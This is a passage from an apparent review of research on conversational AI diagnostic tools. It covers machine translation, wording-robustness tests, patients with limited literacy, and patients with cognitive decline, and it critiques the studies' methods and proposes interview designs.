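One argument against machine translation is that it is least reliable for some of the patients with the fewest alternatives. Google Translate made clinically important errors in 43% of passages in the four less common languages, and clinics often have the most trouble finding interpreters for languages like these. The people using it may also not notice the errors. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on live translated consultations in which health professionals thought they had achieved their goals more than 80% of the time, but were satisfied with the communication only 54% of the time. A doctor who knows she cannot talk to a patient will order more tests or keep looking for an interpreter,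 but she may stop looking if she has a translation that is fluent and wrong.

AI interpretation intended for emergencies may also become routine. An app costs a few cents, while a contracted interpreter costs $7 to $11 every ten minutes, so a clinic may be tempted to cancel the contract, leaving no interpreter available the next time either. Clinics can watch for this by recording every use of AI interpretation and the reason for it. If interpreter use falls while the number of patients who need an interpreter stays the same, the app is replacing interpreters.

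None of these studies compared AI with a relative or with no interpreter, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The argument for using AI in an emergency is still persuasive, provided that staff keep trying to reach an interpreter. Staff should ask one short question at a time, have the patient point or hold up fingers where possible, and check each important answer by asking again in a different way. For example, they can follow "Do you take blood thinners?" with a request to see the patient's medicines. Decisions that can wait, such as consent to a planned operation, should wait for the interpreter, who should also go back over anything the doctor and patient decided through the app.

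## Patients with limited literacy: how wording changes the advice and how questions can be asked

Many people who speak fluent English struggle to type their symptoms or follow written advice. Some have trouble reading and writing. Others read well but have limited health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information), so they may not know which details a doctor needs. A conversational diagnostic tool can fail these patients by changing its advice because of how they write, or by failing to collect the facts needed for a diagnosis.

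### Testing whether wording changes the advice

A wording test keeps the clinical facts the same and changes only the spelling, tone, certainty or vocabulary. Here is an invented message in two versions:

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Standard | Since Tuesday I have been short of breath on the stairs, and both my ankles are swollen. Should I see a doctor? |
| Reworded | since tuesday i cant get my breth on the stairs an both my ankels is swole up. shud i see a doctor |

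The tester sends many such pairs to a model and counts how often the advice changes. Some changes would happen anyway, because an LLM's answers vary between runs. If the advice changes for 10 of 100 messages when they are rerun unchanged, and for 17 when they are reworded, the rewording accounts for about seven percentage points. The tester should also record whether each change is toward staying at home or toward seeking care.

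The best-known test of this kind is *The Medium is the Message*, from MIT (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025). It used 61 cancer cases with patient messages and 147 posts from a Reddit health forum, and made nine separate changes to each. Two altered or removed the patient's gender, and the others added uncertain language, dramatic language, exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or put the text in all lowercase or all capitals. In one case, a woman having immunotherapy for melanoma has a new rash and asks, "should I be concerned about something else?" The uncertain version reads "should I maybe be concerned about something else? I'm not sure." With typing errors it becomes "gshould I be concerned about somekthing else?"

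GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med each answered every version three times. Newer models have since replaced all four. The smaller Llama model then recorded whether each answer, including its own, advised managing at home, visiting a clinician, or having a test or referral. For most cases, the team could compare this advice with a clinician's.

The paper reports an effect of about 7 to 9 percentage points on advice to manage at home. This figure counts changes in either direction, beyond those that occurred when the models answered the original message again. Switches from seeking care to managing at home rose by less, 4.6 points on average. The paper's detailed results therefore do not support the description in MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* of the 7% to 9% effect as an increase in advice to manage at home.

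| Change to the message | All changes in home-care advice (points) | Switches to home care (points) | Switches to home care that clinicians' answers contradicted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Average of all nine, as published | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

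Even 4.6 points may overstate the effect. The nine individual results for switches to home care average 3.8 points, and they exclude patients whose advice switched away from home care.

The results for typing errors and extra spaces matter most here, because Gourabathina and colleagues used them to imitate patients with limited English or little experience with technology. Typing errors often changed the advice, but the rise in switches to home care was small enough to be due to chance. The errors were also unrealistic, because the software inserted or replaced letters at random, whereas people who spell poorly tend to write a word as it sounds. In the published example of extra spaces, the word "male" appears twice, although the patient is a woman. If this is more than a typesetting error, some of the effect came from corrupted text.

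The team also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style and skin cases. Accuracy fell by about 7% on average when they changed the text. The average fall was 7.5% for written case descriptions and 7.6% for conversations of several turns, although the paper and MIT News both describe the problem as worse in conversation.

### Comparing the models with human raters

A change in a model's advice is more worrying if people would have given the same advice both times. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 36 medical students and four LLMs the same three questions about care. Three students rated each of 800 texts, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The team concluded that changes in gender and style affected the models more than the students.

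The choice of measure makes this conclusion less certain. Mutual information measures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the reworded one. It is always low for a rater who nearly always gives the same answer, and the models almost never advised managing at home. Suppose a model advises it for two of 100 patients and its answers never change when the messages are reworded. It scores about 0.10. A student who advises home care for 40 of 100 patients both times, but changes the answer for 26 of them, scores about 0.11 and so looks slightly more consistent. Comparing the number of changed answers would be fairer.

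The students advised home care about 37 percentage points more often than the models did. This does not show that the models were safer, because the study had no correct answers and the students often disagreed with one another. The way researchers ask for advice may affect the result, since the models had to answer yes or no in MedPerturb but wrote a full reply in the earlier study.

The students were more sensitive than the models to another change, which replaced the original case description with an AI-written summary of a simulated interview. With the summaries, they advised home care over 30% more often and recommended fewer tests and referrals. The summaries may have left out or understated important details. Wording tests of tools that interview patients and send clinicians a summary should therefore include the clinician's decision as well as the model's.

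### Why newer tests find smaller effects

Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, replaced medical terms with everyday ones from a published vocabulary. They tested four small models on 100 medical exam questions, 100 questions about research findings and 100 tweets about vaccines. The everyday wording lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

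Accuracy fell by about 2.3 points on the exam questions but only 0.5 on the tweets, where the model had to judge whether the writer favored vaccination. In one exam question, the substitution changed the names of the laboratory tests, which made the question harder to match with the answer options. A patient's message would not cause this problem. With only 100 items per task, most of these differences amount to a few answers.

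False health claims lowered accuracy more. When Zhao and Yang added one to the prompt, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average, even though they labelled the claim as unsupported. The drop ranged from 2.4 points for Llama 3.1-8B to 12.4 for Mistral-7B. Patients with limited health literacy may repeat false claims they have heard without knowing they are wrong. However, software chose each claim in the test by matching words, and some had little to do with the question. A more realistic test would use beliefs that the clinic's patients hold, such as that they can stop blood pressure tablets once they feel well.

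*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger and mostly newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers wrote versions of 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial language, and with high or low signs of health literacy. They also varied how the questions began, which brought the total to 4,320 prompts. Another LLM scored each answer from 1 to 5, with higher scores for answers that left out more of what the patient needed.

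Low-literacy wording raised the score for missing information by 0.12 points, a small effect that appeared in all five models. The models' answers were also slightly less complete and gave fewer concrete next steps. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. Colloquial language did not change the main score, so the effect seems to come from less technical and less organized questions rather than from informality. The difference between the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, was nearly seven times the effect of low-literacy wording.

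The shorter answers may not have been worse for patients. Some of the original questions were very technical, such as how certain cells break down bone after menopause. A woman who asks in plain words why her bones are getting thin may not want that explanation. Xu and colleagues did not penalize simple language, but they also did not ask patients what they understood or would do next. Leaving out when to call a doctor is a clearer loss than leaving out a biological mechanism, so a clinic should score the two separately.

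| Test | Models | Task | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gourabathina and colleagues, *The Medium is the Message* | Four older models | Advice on whether to seek care | 4.6 points more switches to home care |
| Zhao and Yang | Four small models | Exam questions, research questions and tweets | Accuracy 1.4 points lower |
| Xu and colleagues | Five larger models, mostly from 2026 | Answers to low-risk health questions | 0.12 points worse on a five-point scale |

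These results are compatible because overall accuracy can stay the same while more patients are wrongly told to stay at home, if fewer are told to come in unnecessarily. Gourabathina and colleagues found that dangerous errors on the patient messages increased while overall accuracy did not change. A multiple-choice score cannot detect such a shift, and a test of low-risk questions gives few opportunities for dangerous errors. Newer models may well be less sensitive to wording, but none of the three studies tested them on the most important decision, whether a patient needs care now.

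A clinic can run that test itself. With patients' permission, it can collect messages from people with limited literacy and have clinicians write a standard version of each, checking that no fact has changed. Other clinicians should decide in advance which patients need to be seen. The clinic can run both versions through the model several times and count, for each version, how many of those patients get advice to stay at home.

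### AMIE and the simulated patient with poor English

In an interview, the tool has to ask for the facts that a wording test supplies in one message. A *Nature* referee who reviewed the first version of AMIE commented that patients with limited language or literacy may have difficulty writing and reading messages, giving a clear history and answering questions in the order a doctor expects (peer review file for *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, 2025).

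In response, Tu and colleagues had an AI patient act out each of the study's 159 cases in seven ways: cooperative, worried, exaggerating, chatty, angry, easily offended or with poor English. AMIE interviewed all seven versions, and another model checked whether AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one. Accuracy fell most when the patient had poor English, and the drop was statistically significant for lists of every length from one to ten diagnoses. The supplement shows the size of the drop only on a graph. Chatty and worried patients made no significant difference, so irrelevant detail alone does not seem to reduce AMIE's accuracy.

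At first, the team reported this result only in its reply to the referees, commenting that AMIE was robust apart from minor variations. One referee then made publishing the result a condition of acceptance because it was important for health equity.

The article attributes the fall to "low English literacy", but the simulation's instructions described someone who had arrived in the United States a couple of weeks earlier, spoke poor English and did not know the English names of most diseases. A native English speaker who reads at a primary school level has different difficulties, so the result is better evidence about language than about literacy. It also comes from a version of AMIE that Google has since replaced.

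It also does not show whether AMIE did worse than a doctor would have, because no physician interviewed the same patient. The AI patient had instructions to explain its condition badly, so it may have withheld facts that anyone would need for the diagnosis.

In other ways the AI patient was too easy to interview. It always answered in one to three sentences, and its instructions didn't include misreading a question or giving up halfway through. Tu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their main study, where the human actors may have described symptoms with more structure and detail than many real patients would.

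Better patient simulators may help. *PatientSim* (2025) builds its patients from emergency department records and gives each one a persona. Four clinicians checked the conversations from its best open-source model. Clinicians can recognize an implausible medical history, but they may be poor judges of how it feels to read a question and not understand it. Simulated patients are an easy way to find obvious failures before a trial, but the trial should still include people with limited literacy.

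### When people use the model themselves

Tests with human participants suggest that much of a model's medical knowledge doesn't reach its users. In a randomized study published in 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 participants to read medical scenarios and decide what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all since superseded. A control group used any source they liked.

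When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The gap was smaller for deciding where to seek care, partly because the models were not very good at it. They chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on their own, compared with under 44.2% for people using them.

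Participants often left out important details, and some did not follow correct suggestions from the model. They were not ill and had all the facts in front of them. A patient in pain who has to work out which facts matter could do worse, although the study did not test this.

One solution is for the tool to lead the interview. *SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026) describes a Google study in which 13,917 people discussed their own symptoms with one of five randomly assigned versions of an AI agent, all using Gemini Flash 2.0.

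| Version | Who led the conversation |
|---|---|
| Base | The participant, as with an ordinary chatbot |
| Fixed Canonical and Flexible Canonical | The agent, using standard questions taught in medical schools |
| Dynamic Live and Dynamic Final | The agent, choosing its own follow-up questions |

Two weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether a health care provider had given them a diagnosis, then checked whether it was among the agent's top five. All four versions that asked questions were significantly more accurate than the one that let the participant lead.

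A man who thinks he has indigestion may type "my chest feels funny" and not mention his heavy left arm, because he doesn't know it could be a sign of a heart attack. An ordinary chatbot may answer the message as written and suggest an antacid. An agent that asks about his arms, breathing and sweating can get the information it needs even if he doesn't know why it matters. Patients with limited health literacy probably have the most to gain from such questions, but Breda and Sunshine give no results by literacy.

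The comparison has other limits. The base version had no prompt, so other instructions in the prompts could account for some of the difference. Only participants who saw a provider and reported a diagnosis could count toward accuracy, and people with poor access to care are less likely to do either. Participants used a smartphone app, and many supplied Fitbit data, so people who find technology difficult were probably underrepresented. Still, the comparison is the best evidence here for any design change because it was randomized and participants described their own symptoms.

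### Making questions and advice easier to understand

An agent that asks questions helps only if the patient can answer them. The table shows how much evidence there is for the main design changes. None of the studies compared designs among patients whose literacy they had measured.

| Design change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The tool leads the interview | Better diagnoses in a randomized study of the public |
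| An instruction to simplify the language but keep the medical content | Better answers from most models; not tested with patients |
| One question at a time | Used in simulated interviews, but not compared with longer sets of questions |
| Plain words, examples and pictures | Proposed |
| Asking patients to repeat advice in their own words | Proposed |
| Checking the reading level | Proposed |

**One question at a time.** AMIE's instructions for simulated interviews allowed no more than two questions per turn. In a published example about a numb hand, AMIE still asked about weakness, neck pain, arm pain, medical conditions and medicines in a single turn. The AI patient replied with a numbered list, and the AI critic did not object. A real patient might answer only the last question, and the tool could wrongly take the missing answers as "no".

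Doctors also combine several questions into one. One physician in the AMIE study asked an actor with chest pain to confirm that she did not have high blood pressure, diabetes, high cholesterol, a history of smoking or a family history of heart attacks. If a patient replies "yes", the doctor cannot tell whether she has all of these or none. A tool should ask about each one separately and record an unanswered question as unanswered. This makes the interview longer, so developers should also measure how many patients finish it.

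Examples help patients who can't find the right word. In its own interview with the actor playing a patient with chest pain, AMIE asked whether the pain felt like pressure, tightness, burning, stabbing or something else. Without the last option, patients may choose the nearest word on the list even if it is wrong. Pictures can help too, but developers should test them as carefully as words, since a patient may not realize that a drawing of a clock beside a pill means "take this every morning".

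Xu and colleagues wrote a prompt telling models to match the patient's language while keeping the explanation, the warning signs and the next steps. The score for missing information improved by about 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6% for Qwen3.6-Plus. GPT-5.4's score hardly changed, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's got slightly worse, so developers need to test such a prompt on the model they plan to use. The published averages combine high-literacy and low-literacy wording, so they do not show whether the gap between the two narrowed.

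**Reading level checks.** Software can estimate how hard a text is to read. A common formula is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which gives the US school grade at which a reader should understand the text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

By this formula, "Do you have angina?" has a grade of 3.7. "Does your chest hurt or feel tight when you walk up the stairs or carry heavy shopping?" has a grade of 4.9, although far more people would understand it. The formula measures only length, so it also cannot detect familiar words with an unfamiliar medical meaning, such as a "positive" test result that is bad news. A reading level check can flag long sentences for rewriting, but a developer should not treat a low grade as proof that patients will understand.

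The tool can check understanding by asking patients to repeat the advice, a method clinicians call teach-back. For example, it might ask what the patient will do if the pain returns, then assess a reply that may be short and badly spelled. Marking "if it hurt agin i go hospital" as wrong would frustrate a patient who has understood the advice, so the developer should run a wording test on this step too. If the patient's second attempt is also wrong, or the tool cannot classify a reply with confidence, a member of staff should take over.

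A trial of any of these changes should recruit people with limited literacy, measure their literacy with a short test that staff read aloud, and randomly assign them to the old or new design. The main outcome should be whether they can state the correct next step, because a patient may find a tool pleasant and still misunderstand its advice. If 60% can state it with the old design, the trial would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75% with the new one.

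## Patients with cognitive decline: what has been tested and how the conversation can be adapted

The main difficulty for the 78-year-old woman with early dementia is the demand on her memory and attention, which remains even if a conversational diagnostic tool uses plain wording. When the tool asks about her chest pain, she has to remember when the pain began, keep the question in mind while she thinks of the answer, and notice if the tool summarizes her reply incorrectly. If she fails at any of these steps, a false statement can enter the history that the model reasons from.

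| What the interview requires | What she might do | What the model then works with |
|---|---|---|
| Placing events in time | Say the pain began this morning, though she told her daughter about it two days ago | A sudden new pain instead of one that comes and goes |
| Recalling medicines | Forget her blood thinner | A missed risk of bleeding |
| Holding a question in mind | Answer only the last part of a question about sweating, nausea and breathlessness | Two symptoms that seem absent |
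| Remembering her own answers | Report arm pain, then deny it five minutes later | Two conflicting facts |
| Noticing a wrong summary | Agree that she has no allergies | An error that now looks confirmed |

*DischargeBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that explain discharge instructions, includes a simulated patient who forgets current medicines, contradicts earlier answers without realizing it and, when pressed, may say that family would know better. That admission is at least a cue to check another source, which the tool would not get from a confident wrong answer.

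Cognitive decline can affect more than memory. *Beyond Prompt* (2026), which describes a way to simulate cognitively impaired patients, also covers attention, processing speed, reasoning and social cognition. A patient who thinks slowly may know the answer but get cut off because the tool treats her pause as the end of her reply.

### Detecting decline and interviewing people who have it

Much of the research on AI and dementia concerns software that analyzes how people speak to estimate whether they are impaired. Such software can detect impairment from a patient's pauses and repeated words even if it gets every fact about her chest pain wrong, so good detection results do not show that a tool can take her medical history.

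There is far more data on detecting cognitive decline than on interviewing patients who have it. The largest detection study described here has 1,395 participants, while the closest test of a full symptom interview had 30 patients. *Reading between the Lines* (2026) tested LLMs on interviews with 154 German speakers at a dementia screening, and its healthy comparison group came from the same clinic's patients. *Cog-TiPRO* (2025) followed 35 older adults for 18 months, 15 of whom let researchers record their daily commands to Amazon's Alexa.

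### False alarms among multilingual English speakers

Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026), in *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers*, tested CognoMemory, a British screening tool. A virtual agent asks 14 questions in a fixed order, including what has been in the news and where the person went to school. The tool also includes fluency tests, pictures to describe and a passage to read aloud.

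The participants included 1,193 people from across the UK who spoke only English. The other 202 also spoke Somali, Chinese or a language such as Urdu, Punjabi or Arabic, and the team recruited them through four community centers in Sheffield and Bradford. All 202 were healthy, because none of the multilingual people with cognitive impairment knew enough English to complete the test. The table shows how often the best models wrongly classed healthy people as having mild impairment or dementia.

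| Healthy group | People | Average age | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only, younger | 163 | 48 | 12% |
| English only, older | 56 | 83 | 16% |
| Somali speakers | 54 | 41 | 37% |
| Chinese speakers | 47 | 56 | 28% |
| South Asian community, Bradford | 51 | 54 | 31% |
| South Asian community, Sheffield | 50 | 52 | 35% |

Overall, the models flagged 33.2% of the multilingual speakers and 13.2% of the others. Age probably doesn't explain the gap, since the oldest group was flagged at one of the lowest rates. Speech recognition errors probably explain little of it either. The recognizer that transcribed speech for the models got 39% of words wrong for healthy monolingual speakers and 37% to 43% for the multilingual groups.

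The gap seems to come more from the words people chose than from the sound of their voices. A model that used only sound had no significant gap, while models that used transcripts did worse for multilingual speakers on the news, school, fluency and reading questions. South Asian speakers often named places such as Pakistan and Lahore, whereas healthy monolingual speakers mentioned British prime ministers. Place names were also prominent in the answers of people with dementia, so a model may have treated references to a childhood abroad as a sign of illness. Pahar and colleagues did not remove the names to test this.

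Adding healthy multilingual speakers to the training data did not solve the problem. When the team tested the models on a fifth of the Somali speakers, for example, the training data included the other four-fifths, all labelled healthy. Relying on the voice alone would not be a good fix, because the voice-only model correctly cleared only 67% of healthy people on average, compared with 73% for the LLMs that used transcripts. A developer could instead require stronger evidence before flagging a multilingual speaker, but the study included no impaired multilingual speakers, so we can't tell how many ill people that would miss.

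False alarms matter more when most of the people a tool screens are healthy. Suppose a tool screens two groups of 1,000 people, and 100 people in each group have dementia. Its sensitivity is 90% in both groups, but its specificity is 90% in one and 70% in the other.

| | Specificity 90% | Specificity 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Healthy people flagged | 90 | 270 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 50% | 25% |

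The lower specificity doubles referrals from 180 to 360 without finding any more people with dementia. With the false alarm rates from the UK study and a sensitivity of 90% for both groups, about 43% of the monolingual speakers flagged would have dementia, compared with 23% of the multilingual speakers flagged. Everyone flagged then needs a proper assessment, and the average wait for a memory clinic is more than a year, according to *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2025).

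### What happened when patients used these tools

Breithaupt and colleagues also ran the 30-patient test of a symptom interview. Their voice agent, built on Claude 3.5, spoke with adults who had suspected dementia or milder impairment before they saw a specialist. The interview covered about 30 topics, including memory, movement and changes in personality. Eighteen patients brought a companion, usually a spouse or adult child. Everyone whose cognitive difficulties kept them from living fully independently brought one.

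Only 19 of the 30 interviews ran to the end. The agent cut off seven because it mistook something in the conversation for a request to stop. Two patients gave up after more than an hour, and staff ended two interviews because the patients had to leave for their appointments.

The agent still collected a good deal of information. For 25 patients, the researchers compared its transcript with that of a specialist who interviewed the patient up to three months later. The agent identified 83.5% of the symptoms that reviewers judged present after reading both transcripts, and none that they judged absent. These figures exclude symptoms that the agent never discussed or left unclear, so they overstate how complete its histories were. Specialists, however, skipped more symptoms. Across 21 symptoms that matter in any dementia assessment, the agent missed a given symptom in a median of 13% of interviews,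 compared with 30% for specialists. The agent's interviews took longer, with a median of 46 minutes compared with 25 for specialists.

Two smaller trials tested assistants for everyday tasks. *AI-Care* (Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for calendars, to-do lists and medical reminders. In *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program* (Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues, 2026), people received an Alexa device with a screen, which prompted them to work on personal goals such as keeping appointments.

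| Study | Users | Completion | Problems and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breithaupt and colleagues | 30 with suspected impairment | 19 finished the interview | Seven interviews cut off by the agent; 18 users had a companion |
| Yadav and colleagues | 4 women with mild to moderate dementia | All completed three set tasks | No count of errors or help |
| Yiannis and colleagues | 15 with dementia or mild impairment | 14 stayed for 12 weeks; on average they responded to 70% of weekly goals | Recipe function withdrawn; a psychologist helped set goals and researchers set up the program |

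The recipe function failed because of the device's response timing and trouble with voice commands, both of which would also affect a medical interview. Users rated the program an average of 56.3 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, and eight of the 15 felt they had to learn a lot before they could use it.

A phone chatbot that gives speech tests did better, with an average score of 70.4 from 163 people, according to *Digital biomarker co‐design with patients and caregivers*. But its users ranged from people with no symptoms yet to people with early dementia, and the 22 the researchers interviewed averaged 29.3 out of 30 on a cognitive test. Their opinions are a poor guide to how well someone with marked memory loss could use it.

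None of these studies measured diagnostic accuracy, so they do not show how often a conversational tool correctly diagnoses dementia or other illnesses, such as a heart attack, in real patients with cognitive decline. To find out, researchers would need to have the tool and a clinician interview the same patients, then compare their diagnoses with one based on an examination and tests.

### Simulated patients with memory problems

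Simulations give some idea of what such a study might find. Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MoBayes*, tested two systems on 50 synthetic cases with a "dazed" patient, who had poor recall and moderate confusion. One was an LLM used alone. The other, MoBayes, uses an LLM only to ask questions and turn the answers into structured facts, while a separate program calculates the probability of each disease and chooses the next question.

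MoBayes gives uncertain answers less weight. Suppose fever occurs in 80% of patients with one disease and 20% of patients with another, and both diseases start out equally likely. A definite "yes" to fever raises the first disease's probability to 80%. If the program gives "I think so" half weight and treats the other half as a coin toss, the probability rises only to 65%.

Both systems could decline to give a diagnosis. The table converts the published percentages into cases.

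| System and patient | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone, cooperative patient | 25 | 14 | 11 |
| LLM alone, dazed patient | 12 | 12 | 26 |
| MoBayes, cooperative patient | 39 | 9 | 2 |
| MoBayes, dazed patient | 34 | 14 | 2 |

The LLM made half as many correct diagnoses with the dazed patient as with the cooperative one, but part of that drop may come from a change of model. The paper names GPT-5.4-nano as the LLM in this test, yet the figures for the cooperative patient match its figures elsewhere for the larger GPT-5.4. MoBayes also had an advantage because its disease statistics came from the same synthetic collection as the cases.

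MoBayes made far more correct diagnoses for the dazed patient than the LLM did, but also slightly more wrong ones, because it almost always gave a diagnosis. If a clinician takes over whenever a tool gives no diagnosis, the LLM's unanswered cases are less of a failure than its score suggests.

Giving less weight to answers a patient is unsure of does not help when the patient gives a false answer confidently. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) tested five leading LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on interviews with simulated patients in 85 cases. Incoherent speech did not significantly lower accuracy, and occasional contradictions lowered it by an average of about 3 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 10 points when patients withheld facts and by 22 when they invented symptoms. Asking more questions recovered withheld facts but could not make up for invented symptoms.

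The simulated patients were uncooperative, so the results apply only loosely to people with dementia. Each invented symptom came from a script that could point to a particular wrong diagnosis, such as slurred speech in a patient whose real problem was harmless vertigo. A false memory may be less misleading than a symptom scripted this way. Incoherent speech could do more harm in real conversations than in the simulation, because the incoherent simulated patients talked at length and let slip useful facts, while many people with dementia say less.

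More realistic simulators are becoming available. *DemMA* (2026) criticizes earlier ones, including the PatientSim system on which the dazed patient is based, for largely assuming that a patient's cognition is stable. Its simulated patients have different types and stages of dementia, with problems such as repetition and confusion about time that change over the conversation. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) varies recall and disorientation separately, so developers can use it to check whether a tool asks a disoriented patient for history she has left out. *Beyond Prompt* simulates impairments in attention, memory and reasoning separately, which could help show which impairment causes the most problems.

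### Adapting the conversation

Breithaupt and colleagues compared two versions of their agent. The first received the whole interview script at once and often combined several questions, even on unrelated topics. The second received one topic at a time and usually asked one question per turn. The second identified 87.6% of symptoms and the first 78.7%, but with so few patients the difference could be due to chance.

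The one-topic version also took longer, a median of 62 minutes compared with 39, and it sometimes got stuck on a topic or skipped several. Limiting the number of turns per topic would prevent it from getting stuck, and splitting the interview over two sessions would make the length easier to bear.

Patients also need time to answer. The agent waited through five seconds of silence, or ten after a question that called for a longer description. Yadav and colleagues set no strict time limit and broke the system's long spoken replies into smaller pieces, because the synthetic voice otherwise rushed through them. These settings take little effort to add, so a developer can offer them to everyone and let people who answer quickly move on. That is safer than switching them on when software detects impairment, because detection is often wrong for multilingual speakers.

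**Repetition.** Rephrasing a question and adding a concrete example can help a patient who has lost the thread. Asking about a fact again later, in different words, tests whether the answer is stable. But one patient in the 30-person test complained of repetitive questions, so a tool should ask again only about facts that could change the diagnosis or its urgency.

Patients do not have to remember a summary that stays on the screen. Breithaupt and colleagues told their agent to avoid repeating what people said, but noticed that patients began to speak more naturally when it briefly summarized or clarified their answers.

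This does not show that patients can spot mistakes in a summary. Asking "Did the pain start on Monday or today?" is a better check than asking "The pain started today, is that right?", which invites a yes. In a study, developers could put a harmless error into some summaries, count how many patients correct it, and explain the error afterwards.

**Checking answers against the record.** The AI-Care assistant takes information about medicines and allergies from a list that a caregiver has verified. Neither the patient nor the software can change the list during a conversation, so an allergy can't be deleted because the patient forgot it. In a diagnostic interview, however, the patient may be right and the list out of date. A list of prescriptions also doesn't show whether the patient takes the medicines. The tool should give the clinician both versions and show where each came from. If the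 record contains no dementia diagnosis, that should carry little weight, since many people with dementia have never been diagnosed.

**Pausing and resuming.** If someone makes an unrelated request mid-task, AI-Care stores the unfinished task, handles the request, then asks for any missing details instead of guessing them. A diagnostic tool could do the same when a patient tires. It should convert words such as "yesterday" into dates before saving them, because they will be wrong if the interview resumes on another day. It should also ask for confirmation before ending a conversation, which might have prevented some of the seven cases in which the agent cut off an interview. An interview about chest pain should not be postponed to another day, even if the patient is tired.

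Asking more questions does not correct a false answer, so a tool should bring in a clinician when an important contradiction remains after one attempt to resolve it. Minor contradictions are common and did little harm in the simulations, and handing over every one would overwhelm staff. It therefore makes sense to limit handovers to contradictions about allergies, blood thinners, when a serious symptom began, and other facts that could change what happens next. If one version of the patient's account describes an emergency, the tool should act on that version until a clinician resolves the contradiction.

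A tool can also hand over when the diagnosis is uncertain. In MoBayes, the developer sets how probable a disease must be before the system names it. In tests with cooperative simulated patients, raising this threshold from 20% to 95% cut the share of cases it diagnosed from 96% to 64% and raised accuracy from 81% to 88%. The right threshold for patients with memory loss is unknown.

The evidence for most of these changes is thin. Only one, covering a single topic at a time, was compared with the full script in real patients using a measure of the information collected. The others are reasonable precautions, but each needs to be tested separately because using them all could make the interview too long to finish.

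### When a caregiver joins

A relative can supply dates, medicines and changes that the patient has not noticed, but the two may not speak freely in front of each other. In the 30-person test, some companions agreed with the patient's account even when they seemed to know otherwise, then gave the specialist a different one. Some said they had not wanted to upset the patient in an interview they knew doctors would not use. Patients took almost three turns for each companion turn, compared with 1.5 when a specialist led the conversation. Breithaupt and colleagues plan to interview patients and companions separately by phone.

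The opposite risk is that the caregiver's account replaces the patient's. A daughter who lives elsewhere may not know that her mother is in pain at night, and may say that she sleeps well. In the Alexa trial, several participants shared an email address with their care partner, and Yiannis and colleagues warn that some questionnaire answers may have come from the partner. If a diagnostic tool has a single login for both people, its developer cannot tell whose symptoms or opinions the tool has recorded.

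The tool should therefore ask the patient first, invite the caregiver to add to the patient's answers, and label every statement with its source. When the accounts differ, the summary should include both. Each person also needs a chance to speak alone, because a caregiver may hold back to spare the patient's feelings and a patient may be afraid of the caregiver.

Interviews with users suggest that the right amount of caregiver control depends on how severe the patient's impairment is. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 45 people with cognitive impairment used generative AI for purposes including health questions, memory training and companionship. They concluded that caregiver oversight and restrictions on the AI helped people with severe impairment but could take decisions away from people with mild impairment.

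That conclusion is better supported for mild impairment. Meng and colleagues interviewed 31 people directly, all with mild or moderate impairment. For the other 14, including all 11 with severe impairment, they interviewed a caregiver, who was a doctor in half the cases. They note that conflicts over control become harder to see as people lose the ability to object. A lack of complaints from people with severe dementia is therefore weak evidence that they accept the restrictions.

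A tool also cannot depend on a caregiver being there. Yadav and colleagues cite an estimate that at least a quarter of older adults with dementia live alone. The Alexa trial required a care partner in close contact, so its results cannot show how people without one would manage. For these patients, the clinic needs a staff member who can fill the care partner's role by phone.

### Consent

A diagnosis of dementia does not by itself mean that a person cannot consent. A patient may understand that a computer will ask about her pain, but not what it means to let a company keep the recording. Staff should explain the interview and the storage of the recording as separate decisions and ask her to describe each in her own words. Meng and colleagues obtained written consent from every participant and, where someone's capacity was limited, from a caregiver as well. Asking both keeps the patient involved.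 Local law determines who may decide for a patient who cannot consent at all. Even if that person agrees, the interview should stop if the patient objects or becomes distressed.

She may also forget what she agreed to. When Yadav and colleagues asked whether their chatbot seemed like a real person, one of the four users answered "in between". At the start of every session and again after a long pause, a tool should say that it is a computer, who will see the answers, and when. Patients in the 30-person study were told that clinicians would not review the transcripts immediately, and a team member checked each one within 24 hours. That is far too slow for chest pain, so a tool that asks about new symptoms needs a way to alert staff at once.

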